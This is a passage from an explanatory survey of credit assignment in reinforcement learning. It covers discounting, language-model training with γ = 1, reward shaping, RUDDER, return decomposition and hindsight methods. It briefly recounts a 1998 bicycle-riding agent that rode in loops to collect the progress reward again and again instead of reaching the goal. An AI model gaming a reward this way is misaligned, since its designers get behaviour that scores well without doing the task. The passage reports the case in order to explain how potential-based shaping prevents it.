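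The discount can also vary with the state or the action. The weight of a later reward is then the product of the discounts along the way. A designer could use 1 while the agent waits for a delivery and a lower value in places where it might break down. Fedus and colleagues point to work by Silviu Pitis that gives a formal basis for such discounts. They think varying the discount may be needed because danger often depends on the policy. An agent that drives recklessly, for example, has a shorter life expectancy than one that drives carefully. The designer still has to choose the discounts, and a wrong value at one frequently visited state changes the weight of every reward beyond it.

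### Several discounts at once

If γ represents survival, using a single value assumes that the agent knows the risk. Fedus and colleagues consider an agent that does not. Following the biologist Peter Sozou, they show that if the agent's beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving t steps is

1/(1 + kt)

*Hyperbolic discounting* fits many experiments on people and animals better than exponential discounting does. Its curve flattens at long delays because an agent that has survived for a long time is probably in a safe environment.

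Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans. With k = 0.05, the 10 points at step 100 are worth 1.7 at the start and the 30 points at step 250 are worth 2.2, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. If it applies the same curve again at every step, it switches to the 10 points after step 45. An exponential discounter never switches, because each step that passes raises both values by the same factor. Uncertainty about risk alone does not cause the reversal, because an agent that treated surviving 45 steps as evidence that the environment is safe would keep to its plan.

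One-step TD learning depends on each step multiplying the future by the same factor, which a hyperbolic curve does not do. Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the curve as a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = (1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(1/k − 1) γᵗ dγ

Their network learns action values for a range of discounts at once and approximates the hyperbolic value with a weighted sum of them. They first tested it in a small environment where the agent chooses among paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and the risk of dying varies from episode to episode. When the assumed distribution of risk was correct, the mean squared error of the hyperbolic values was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single γ they tried. When the true risk followed a uniform distribution, the advantage almost disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for the best single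 γ.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and scores improved in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they trained another version that learned values for all the discounts but used only one to choose its actions, and it did nearly as well. The gain on Atari therefore seems to come from learning to predict over several horizons, which gives the network more to learn from, rather than from hyperbolic preferences. Atari games also have little of the varying risk that would make those preferences useful.

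### Is a discounted objective well defined?

Naik and colleagues recommend average reward and also argue that, in continuing tasks, discounting does not define an optimization problem once the agent uses function approximation. Function approximation means using a neural network or another compact formula instead of a table with an entry for every state. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists with a table, but a network cannot represent every policy, so it may have to accept a worse result in one state to get a better one in another.

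Suppose a network cannot distinguish two rooms and has to choose the same action in both. Going left is better in room A and going right is better in room B. Neither policy is better in every state, so the definition does not identify a best one, and the designer has to specify how much each room matters.

One choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, but then γ no longer affects which policy is best. If the agent starts in a state drawn from its long-run distribution, every later step has the same distribution, so the expected reward at each step is the long-run average r̄. The discounted sum is r̄/(1 − γ), and the policy that maximizes it also maximizes r̄. Naik and colleagues conclude that the discount is then just a setting of the algorithm. They warn that this does not fix ordinary methods such as Q-learning, which choose the action with the highest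 discounted value in each state. Changing γ can still change the policy those methods produce, as in the choice between 1 and 2.

An obvious reply is to weight only the states in which the agent starts. This gives every policy a single number, so there is a well-defined best policy. Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that it gives too much importance to the beginning of a life that never ends, since the agent may never return to its starting states. This is an objection to the choice of objective and doesn't show that the objective fails to exist. The survival interpretation also weakens the objection. If the agent really has a 1% chance of dying at each step, its life is short, so the beginning matters, and the discounted value from the start is the total reward it can expect.

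The objection does not apply directly to tasks with real episodes, where Naik and colleagues accept the sum of rewards as a natural objective. But they argue that tasks with extremely long episodes are episodic "in name only" and that designers should treat them as continuing.

### What language-model training uses

Language-model developers usually do not discount rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Every response ends, so the return is finite without a discount. With γ = 1, the final reward counts in full for every token, whereas with γ = 0.999, the first token of a 23,000-token response would receive about one ten-billionth of it.

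Developers still sometimes use a discount to reduce noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that several implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback keep γ slightly below 1 when they estimate advantages, but leave the final reward undiscounted. Theory has lagged behind the use of γ = 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) points out that most proofs that policy gradients converge assume a γ below 1, and provides an analysis for γ = 1 that covers policies giving every action some probability, as language models normally do.

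Where researchers do discount rewards in language-model training, the aim is often to make the model finish sooner. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of a successful response, the expected reward for γ near 1 is approximately

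p[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties, which is Blackwell optimality again. For example, if one policy is right 90% of the time using 500 tokens and another is right 89% of the time using 300, the first scores higher at γ = 0.99999, but the second scores higher at γ = 0.9999.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Responses to harder competition problems also became shorter, with accuracy rising on some sets and falling by about a percentage point on another. Ayoub and colleagues reported the discount that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for each model, but not that every value below 1 is safe. When they lowered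 γ further on a smaller model, accuracy could fall.

Some work on agents that finish tasks over several turns discounts rewards per turn. In *GEM* (2025), a model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower", and a lower γ led it toward the efficient strategy of halving the range each time. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts per turn when training models to use tools, and reports that the choice of γ was crucial. Other multi-turn work does not discount. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household and science tasks with γ = 1, and every turn shares the reward for the final result.

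### What happens after the episode ends

An undiscounted return counts every reward in the episode equally and nothing after the episode ends. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formally describes text generation as a process in which the token that ends the response leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which has no reward. The value of that state is zero by definition. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a response that reaches the maximum length ends the episode in the same way.

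Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for writing software that passes its tests, and six months later the software corrupts a customer's records. The return is 1 whether or not the records survive. Raising γ makes no difference, because γ is already 1 and the return doesn't include the damage. By contrast, an agent in an endless task with γ = 0.9999987 and one action a minute would give half weight to a consequence a year away.

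The end of an episode therefore cuts off consequences more sharply than a discount does. In the 10-or-30 example, ending the episode at step 200 makes the 30 points worthless at any γ. Developers choose where episodes end. If each reply in a conversation is a separate episode, a reply that confuses the user is not penalized for the wasted messages that follow, but it can be if the whole conversation is one episode.

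Bootstrapping can sometimes account for rewards beyond a cut-off. If a developer stops a continuing task at step 200 only to save time, the learner can replace the missing rewards with its value estimate for the state at that step. It needs a source for that estimate, such as other runs that continued past step 200. The standard formulation sets the value after a finished response to zero, so a later consequence can influence the return only if the final reward reflects a prediction of it. For example, a reviewer might notice the line of code that will corrupt the records and give the response a low score.

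## Can a late reward be moved to the actions that earned it?

The methods described so far leave each reward at the step where it arrives and pass information about it to earlier steps through value estimates. Developers can also change the rewards so that the agent receives them sooner, ideally at the steps that earned them. The agent may then learn to collect the new rewards instead of doing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because it could earn the progress reward again on every lap.

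### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such "bugs" to the form of the extra reward and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

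With γ = 1, a loop earns no extra reward, because any potential the agent gains along the way is lost by the time it returns. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the same holds for the discounted sum when γ is below 1. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Shaping turns each action value Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which leaves the advantages unchanged.

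Suppose the designer of the key-and-door world assigns a potential of 5 to states where the agent holds the key and 0 to all other states. Taking the key then earns −1 + 5 = 4 immediately. The agent loses the 5 when the episode ends, so the last reward is 5 if the door opens and −5 if it does not. The totals are still 9 and −1. If the designer did not subtract the 5 at the end, the agent would pick up the key even if it opened nothing.

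*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the condition is necessary. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, and a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result and characterizes all the transformations that preserve a particular task's optimal policies.

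Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. A bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, as course slides from Brown University (2024) note, but it does not change the optimal policy.

The original reward also stays at the end of the episode, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that learning can still be exponentially slow. The exception is when the potential of each state is its true value. Each shaped reward then equals the TD error of a perfectly accurate critic, so taking the key earns its advantage of 4.5 immediately and no delay remains. But this requires the designer to know the true values already, in which case there is little need for learning.

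### How RUDDER redistributes a return

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns similar numbers from finished episodes. It assumes that episodes end, that γ is 1, and that the agent receives its whole return as a single reward at the end. If a task has earlier rewards, RUDDER first adds them up and moves the sum to the end.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Their first theorem is that return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. *Reward redistribution* replaces the late reward with earlier rewards that add up to the same total in every episode, so the new process is always return-equivalent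 to the original.

The theorem says nothing about speed. Leaving the reward at the end also counts as a redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define a redistribution as *optimal* if, after any state and action, the rewards that follow the immediate one add up to zero on average. They prove that this is the case exactly when the expected reward at each step is the change in the original action value:

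E[Rₜ₊₁] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The value before the first action counts as 0. In the key-and-door world, taking the key then earns 7 immediately, and walking past it earns 1. At the door, an agent with the key receives a further +2 if the door opens and −8 if it stays shut. An agent without the key receives +9 if the door opens and −1 if it stays shut. Over many episodes, the rewards at the door average 0 in both cases, so the learner only has to average the immediate reward for each action. These averages can differ from the true Q-values, but by the same amount for every action in a state, so the advantages are correct.

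The Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER estimates the changes in them. It trains an LSTM on finished episodes to predict the whole episode's return at every step from the states and actions so far. RUDDER then rewards each action with the resulting change in the prediction. In the following example, a courier agent finishes with a return of 20.

| Action | Predicted return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
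| Accepts an order for a vase | 50 | 50 |
| Packs the vase in foam | 80 | +30 |
| Loads the van | 80 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut over cobblestones | 20 | −60 |
| Hands over the parcel | 20 | 0 |

The redistributed rewards add up to 20. Packing the vase earns a reward even though the delivery went badly, and the loss goes to the shortcut. The 50 for accepting the order is mostly the usual return for this kind of job, so the learner can tell little about the action from it without comparing it with what other first actions receive.

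If the actual return had been 26, the redistributed rewards would have been 6 short. RUDDER adds this difference as an extra reward after the last step. This keeps the total equal to the actual return despite errors in the model and chance in the final reward, but the extra reward comes as late as the original one.

### Correct totals and fast learning

A learner can use the redistributed rewards in two ways. One is to add up all the rewards from an action onward, which gives packing the vase 30 + 0 − 60 + 0 = −30. This is the actual return of 20 minus the earlier prediction of 50, so it is Monte Carlo credit with a baseline. This credit is right on average even if the LSTM is poor, but it includes the noise from the shortcut.

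If the learner uses only the immediate reward, packing gets +30. This removes the noise from later decisions and makes RUDDER fast, but it is correct only if the predictions are accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe an intermediate version that estimates the average of the remaining rewards and adds it as a correction. They argue that learning works even with a poor redistribution because the optimal policies stay the same, but acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove.

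The timing of the redistributed rewards matters too. If a method moved the entire return of each finished episode to the first step, the totals would be correct and the theorem would hold. But most learners credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, so every action except the first would get 0. RUDDER avoids this because each prediction uses only the past. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered splitting up a prediction with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, but they preferred differences between predictions because the alternatives use information from later in the episode and tend to produce noisier rewards.

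A change in predicted return resembles a TD error, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that their LSTM is a kind of value function. But they report that their first attempt, which used an LSTM as an ordinary value function, failed. Returns vary so much at the start of an episode that early predictions take a long time to become accurate. The difference between two consecutive predictions can be useful much sooner, because their errors tend to cancel. If the LSTM predicts 65 and then 95 when the correct values are 50 and 80, packing the vase still gets the correct credit of 30.

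RUDDER uses an LSTM partly because an LSTM's prediction of the return tends to stay the same until it stores a new event. A network without memory has to predict the return anew from every state, so its errors vary from step to step and create false rewards.

### Explaining away

A model can predict the return accurately and still assign no credit to the action that earned it. In the key-and-door world, the state includes whether the agent is holding the key, so a model can predict a high return from the last state alone, without registering when the agent picked up the key. Its prediction may stay flat until the end of the episode and then jump, which leaves the reward at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*, because the later state accounts for the return without the earlier action.

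Their remedy is to give the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. The input for the key is then nonzero only when the agent takes it, so the LSTM has to store the event at that moment. The theory assumes that these differences are statistically independent, so the LSTM cannot infer an earlier one from a later one. For Atari games, they used the difference between consecutive screens but also included the current screen, which may show the results of earlier actions. They also trained the LSTM to predict the return at every step, to encourage it to store important events early. Explaining away still occurred in at least one game, Double Dunk.

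### The experiments of 2018

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks, each difficult for a different kind of method. In Grid World, the agent can defuse a time bomb for a large, uncertain reward at the end, or run away and collect small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned fastest at every delay they tested. In The Choice, the first action determines the expected return, and random events afterwards add noise. In Trace-Back, the best first two moves give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any others give 50 immediately.

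The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed. Q(λ) is Q-learning with eligibility traces, and the ranges cover two versions of RUDDER.

| Task | Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q(λ) | Best shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice | 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | not tested |
| The Choice | 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 | not tested |
| Trace-Back | 6 | 727–996 | not tested | 14,720 | 4,036 |
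| Trace-Back | 20 | 1,049–1,159 | not tested | 186,874 | 35,852 |

RUDDER's learning time barely depends on the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe it as exponentially faster than Q(λ), but in the results for these two tasks, Q(λ)'s learning time does not grow exponentially. It grows roughly with the delay to the power of 1.4 in The Choice and with the square of the delay in Trace-Back. They also left Monte Carlo learning out of the Trace-Back comparison, but acknowledge that it would have solved that task very quickly. Still, no other method did well on all the tasks.

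Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. A split at least this uneven would be common if each game were a coin toss, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general improvement. The gains were much larger in four games that they selected because high scores depend on late rewards. The delay is the number of frames between the first relevant action and the reward.

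| Game | Source of the late reward | Delay (frames) | RUDDER | PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Striking pins | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | Navigating the map | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | Finding treasure | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | Collecting divers | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the turn to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. But in Hero, errors in the LSTM's predictions created spurious rewards, and RUDDER's final score was 15,068, compared with 32,383 for the baseline.

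Arjona-Medina and colleagues list such spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations, along with the LSTM's trouble with very long sequences. They add that training an LSTM may not be worth the time if rewards are not delayed. On Atari, they redistributed rewards only within chunks of about 500 frames, so the experiments did not test redistribution over longer delays. To protect the agent from bad predictions, they also mixed the redistributed rewards with the original ones. They gave the redistributed rewards less weight as the LSTM's prediction error grew, and none once the error exceeded a fifth of the highest return so far.

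### What later methods assume

Later methods replace the LSTM's running prediction with other ways of dividing the return. The simplest is IRCR, which gives each state-action pair the average return of all episodes that contain it. It assumes nothing about how the return arises and treats every step within an episode as contributing equally. An action that appears mainly in high-return episodes therefore gets a high reward, whether or not it helped.

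*Least-squares decomposition* assumes that the return is a sum of separate rewards, one per step, each depending only on the current state and action. It looks for the rewards R̂ that minimize the average of

[R_ep − Σₜ R̂(sₜ, aₜ)]²

where R_ep is the return of the episode. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, note that this suits returns such as the distance a robot has run or the number of products a factory has made.

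The method is less suitable when actions only work in combination. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for pressing two buttons in the same episode and nothing for pressing just one. If the state doesn't record which buttons the agent has pressed, no sum of separate rewards can fit this, because each button would have to be worth 0 alone and the two together 10. If the state does record the first press, the method can fit the returns perfectly by giving all 10 points to the second press, but the learner still has to carry the credit back to the first by ordinary means.

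Even when the return is a sum, there may be too little data to recover its parts. A thousand episodes of a thousand steps each provide only a thousand returns, but they can contain up to a million different state-action pairs. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and warn that a decomposition can fit the returns well and still be of little use for training a policy.

Ren and colleagues' method, *randomized return decomposition*, favours splitting the return evenly across an episode's steps. It picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K to predict the whole return. Suppose an episode has two steps and a return of 10. If the model assigns 10 to one step and 0 to the other, a sample of one step predicts either 20 or 0, with a squared error of 100. If it assigns 5 to each, the prediction is always right. In general, the method adds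 a penalty for predicted rewards that vary within an episode. Ren and colleagues proved that the penalty disappears when K = T, which gives least-squares decomposition, and that K = 1 gives IRCR's rewards divided by T if all episodes have the same length. Sampling also reduces the computation needed for long episodes.

The penalty helps when many steps each contribute a little, but it hurts when one step matters far more than the rest. Ren and colleagues reported substantial improvements over earlier methods on simulated robots that received their reward only at the end. But researchers typically build these benchmarks by taking a task with a reward at every step and revealing only the sum. The return is therefore a sum of separate rewards by construction, so these benchmarks fit the assumption better than a task like the two buttons would.

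*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes a weaker assumption. Its method cuts an episode into two parts at a random point and trains a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return. A part's score can depend on the whole sequence of events in it, so it could account for two buttons the agent pressed in the same part. The reward for the fourth step, for example, is the score of the first four steps minus the score of the first three. A second network then averages these differences over the histories that lead to the same state and action.

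An episode of T steps has about T possible cuts, so each return provides many training examples. Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting action values differ from the true ones only by an amount that depends on the state, provided that the two scores add up to the return. This condition is hard to meet when one button is pressed before the cut and the other after it.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a few successful demonstrations are available and all follow the same strategy. It turns each demonstration into a sequence of events and lines up the sequences with software that biologists use to compare proteins. Events that the demonstrations share, especially rare ones, form a profile of the strategy. As the agent acts, it earns a reward whenever its own sequence comes to match the profile better.

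After training on 2, 5 or 10 episodes of a small task with a key and a chest, this method detected the important events 96% of the time on average, compared with 46% for an LSTM. Patil and colleagues also used ten human demonstrations to teach an agent to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, with a reward only for the diamond. The agent succeeded in 0.1% of attempts, which corresponds to roughly 80% success on each of the task's 31 subtasks. The alignment found the subtasks, but the agent first learned to perform them by imitating people, so redistribution explains only part of the result. If the demonstrations follow different strategies, the method may find no shared events and leave the reward at the end.

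*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a return among the members of a team as well as over time. It uses the final state of the episode to set the shares, each of which is a positive fraction of the return. The shares add up to exactly the original return, but no step can get negative credit in an episode with a positive return. In the vase example, the shortcut would get a positive share of the 20 points instead of −60.

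Researchers have also redistributed rewards within the responses of language models. Zhang describes RED, which estimates how much each token contributed to a whole response's score by fitting a linear regression to the scoring model's internal activations. RED improved PPO training compared with equal credit for all tokens. But if the scoring model gives higher scores for long words than for correct reasoning, RED will carry that bias over to the rewards for individual tokens. T-REG has the language model write both correct and incorrect solutions, and gives more credit to the tokens whose probabilities differ most between them.

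*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to segments of a model's written reasoning. Each segment should get credit for the change it causes in the expected reward. Measuring this directly means having the model finish its answer several times from the end of each segment. With 20 segments and 8 attempts per segment, each response would require 160 extra completions. The paper describes this as too slow for training unless the segments are much longer, which makes the credit coarser. Its method instead estimates the expected reward using the model and a small set of known reference answers, so it is best suited to questions whose answers are easy to check.

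### When a good prediction credits the wrong action

A return decomposition learns which steps help to predict the return, and these are not always the steps that caused it. Suppose that in every episode so far, an agent has either switched off a lamp just before taking the key or done neither. A least-squares model fits the returns equally well however it splits the reward between the two actions. Randomized return decomposition tends to divide it equally. RUDDER's LSTM can predict the high return as soon as the lamp goes off, so switching off the lamp gets all the reward.

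More episodes of the same kind do not help, because the predictions are already correct. The agent has to try one action without the other. Once it takes the key and leaves the lamp on, the prediction rises at the key, and once it switches off the lamp and leaves the key, the prediction falls. Assigning credit well therefore depends on exploration as well as an accurate model. Align-RUDDER has the same problem if every demonstrator switched off the lamp.

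A learner cannot explore if it only has records of other people's decisions. Suppose technicians order an inspection when a machine rattles, and the records include the inspection but not the rattle. A rattling machine survives the year 50% of the time with an inspection and 20% without one. Quiet machines are never inspected and survive 90% of the time. If survival is worth 100 points, an accurate model predicts 50 points after an inspection and 90 without one. An inspection therefore appears to lower the expected score by 40 points, although it raises a rattling machine's expected score by 30.

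A learner that used the complete returns from the same records would also make this error, so redistribution did not cause it, but redistribution cannot remove it either. An agent that learns from its own actions avoids the error as long as the model has all the information that the policy uses to choose those actions.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tries to move rewards closer to the causes of outcomes. Its method, Explanatory World Models, uses a graph that links each outcome to the events that explain it, and moves part of the reward to those events. If one of them has an explanation of its own, some of the reward moves further back. For example, part of the penalty for losing a vase might move from the delivery to the shortcut, and then to the late start that made the driver hurry. The total reward stays the same at every stage, but it would do so even if the explanation were wrong,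 so a correct total is not evidence that the reward has reached the right action.

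## Can hindsight or counterfactuals show which action mattered?

Once an episode is over, the learner can use its outcome to judge each earlier action. The methods in this section compare that outcome with the outcomes that other actions would probably have produced. In small tasks with one long delay, they are often much faster than standard methods at finding the action that mattered, but there is less evidence from larger tasks. Most of these methods also rely on a learned model of how actions affect outcomes, so errors in the model can lead them to assign credit wrongly.

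### Inferring the action from the outcome

Suppose an agent presses a red button in half of its episodes and a blue button in the other half, and half of all episodes succeed. If the agent pressed red in 80% of the successful episodes, red seems to help. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of comparison into a family of learning rules (HCA).

The policy's probability π(a|s) is how likely action a was in state s beforehand. The *hindsight probability* h(a|s, z) is how likely it is that the agent took a, given that outcome z followed. The probability that a and z both occur can be written in two ways:

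π(a|s) P(z|s, a) = P(z|s) h(a|s, z)

Rearranging gives Bayes' rule in the form that HCA uses:

h(a|s, z) / π(a|s) = P(z|s, a) / P(z|s)

For the red button, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so success is 1.6 times as likely after red as it is overall. The probability of success after red is therefore 1.6 × 50% = 80%. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome, and a ratio below 1 means it made the outcome less likely.

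One version of HCA uses the return Z as the outcome. Its formula for the advantage is

A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, Z)) Z]

where the average covers episodes in which the agent took a in state s. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, pressing red earns a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 after a success and 0 after a failure. Red succeeds 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. This matches the usual definition, Q − V = 0.8 − 0.5. Blue earns 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 after a success, which averages to −0.3. The learner needs no value function, which Pignatelli and colleagues single out as a novelty of the approach.

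The other version uses future states as outcomes, and multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrives:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a|s, sₖ) / π(a|s)) rₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the average covers all episodes from s, whichever action the agent took. Each success therefore adds 1.6 to the estimate for red and 0.4 to the estimate for blue, even if the agent pressed blue. Since half of all episodes succeed, the estimates average 0.8 and 0.2, which are the correct values. A Monte Carlo learner would learn about red only from episodes where it pressed red.

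Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three very small tasks, with 100 runs each. In one, the agent could walk along a chain or take a shortcut to the goal at any step. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor even after 1,000 episodes, but HCA's stayed more accurate. In another, the first decision determined the final reward, and the states in between gave random rewards. Bootstrapping failed because those states looked the same whichever decision the agent had made. Monte Carlo learning worked, but the random rewards made it noisy, and the state version of HCA was the most robust. The return version did no better than Monte Carlo because the returns it relied on contained the same noise.

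The last task had no delay, and its two actions led to similar, noisy rewards. Both versions beat the standard method. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, the state version lost its advantage but the return version kept it.

The return version fails when the return reveals the action. In the key-and-door example, returns of 9 and −1 occur only with the key, and returns of 10 and 0 only without it. The hindsight probability of the action taken is therefore always 1. If p is the policy's probability of taking the key, the formula gives an average credit of 7(1 − p) to taking the key and p to walking past it. The two credits are equal at p = 7/8, so the learner would settle at taking the key 87.5% of the time, although it should always take it.

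The theorem behind the formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that the action remains possible whatever the return. But such cases are common. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) reports that the return version is biased in many relevant environments, even with exact hindsight probabilities.

### Sending value back through memory

When an agent with a memory tries to predict a reward, what it looks up is another source of information about the past. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses this information in an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport (TVT). The agent stores a summary of every step and retrieves old ones using *attention*, which weights each stored step by how well it matches the current query.

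When the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough, TVT takes its value estimate from the following step and adds part of it to the rewards at the remembered steps:

rₜ ← rₜ + α wₜ V

Here wₜ is the attention weight on step t, and α is a separate discount for the jump, set to 0.9 in one of the paper's tasks. With that α, if the agent stands at a door, expects 10 points and puts a weight of 0.6 on the moment it picked up the key, that moment gets a bonus of 5.4. The bonus doesn't shrink with the number of steps in between. TVT skips very recent steps, which ordinary learning can handle.

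In the main experiment, the agent first explored two rooms, one of which contained a coloured square. It then spent 30 seconds collecting apples worth 5 points each, and finally earned 10 points if it chose the matching colour from four squares. Looking for the square earned nothing at the time, and the apple rewards varied widely. TVT learned to look for the square, while the same agent without TVT scored about 4.5 in the final room. Random choice would score 3.25, according to the version published in 2019, and the agent without TVT did slightly better because it sometimes saw the square by accident.

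TVT also learned a task with two delays, in which the agent needed a key to reach the coloured square. However, the agent must first succeed by accident, because it has to learn which memories predict the reward before TVT can send value back to them. A remembered event can also help predict the reward without having caused it. Hung and colleagues call TVT a heuristic and warn that false matches can bias behaviour in tasks with no long delays. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent generally did as well with TVT as without it, but slightly worse on one.

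Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced attention with a regression. Their model predicts the reward at each step from the current state and all earlier ones:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) Σₖ c(sₖ), summed over all steps k before t

The term b is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself. The gate g, between 0 and 1, determines whether the past matters at this step, and c is how much each earlier state contributes. The gate can be near 0 at the apples and near 1 at the door. If c is 10 when the agent picks up the key, the learner can multiply that value by a constant and add it to the reward immediately. Ordinary TD learning then only has to deal with the short delay.

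Raposo and colleagues tested this on Catch, a game in which a paddle catches falling balls. They gave the agent no reward until the end of 20 attempts, when it received a point for each catch. With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps. Without them, it averaged 13 after 200 million. They ran each version four times. The task suits the model, because the final reward is a plain sum of earlier events.

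On the Atari game Skiing, which has a long reward delay, the method reached human performance with 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, the previous record holder. The same agent without synthetic returns failed to learn. This comparison uses each agent's best run, and the published learning curves show only the four best, so the result gives little evidence of how reliably the method learns.

The model also assumes that past events matter at only one later state. If a key opened two doors worth 10 points each, c would still be 10, although the key is worth 20. Because the model is a regression, it can also credit a lamp that the agent always switches off before taking the key, just as return decomposition can.

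### Why a longer memory is not enough

An agent that remembers everything may still have a credit assignment problem. In the maze experiments from the first section, Ni and colleagues found that transformers could remember a sign in far longer mazes than those in which they could learn to go and look at it.

Hung and colleagues found the same gap with a different design. When they showed the coloured square to the agent automatically, it solved the task without TVT, and the number of episodes it needed hardly changed as the delay rose from 0 to 60 seconds. It did so even with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of less than two seconds. When the agent had to find the square itself, its memory alone was not enough. In the key-and-door task, by contrast, the obstacle was noise in the return, since an agent without a large memory succeeded with γ = 1 as long as the apple rewards varied little.

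The same reasoning applies to language models with longer contexts. A long context lets a model consult its earlier actions when it chooses the next one, which can help it correct a mistake if the consequence appears while the task is still running. But the later reward is not in the context when the model takes the early action. To make a good early action more likely next time, training has to change the model's weights, and that still requires determining how much credit the action deserves. Memory can supply this information, as it does in TVT, but only if the learning rule uses it.

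### Separating skill from luck

HCA uses the outcome to infer which action was likely taken. Another approach is to estimate how much of the outcome was luck and subtract it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a girl who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because one teammate turns out to be excellent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and she expected an even match, an ordinary baseline is 0 and all her actions get a credit of +1. Suppose that teams with this teammate win 95% of the time. A baseline that accounts for the teammate's skill is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and her credit falls to 0.1.

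Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) learns such baselines. A network reads the whole episode and produces a summary Φ of what happened, and the credit for an action is

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

The summary Φ may use information from the future, but it must not reveal the action. If Φ included the final score, V would equal the return, and every action would get zero credit, as if nothing the agent did had mattered. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

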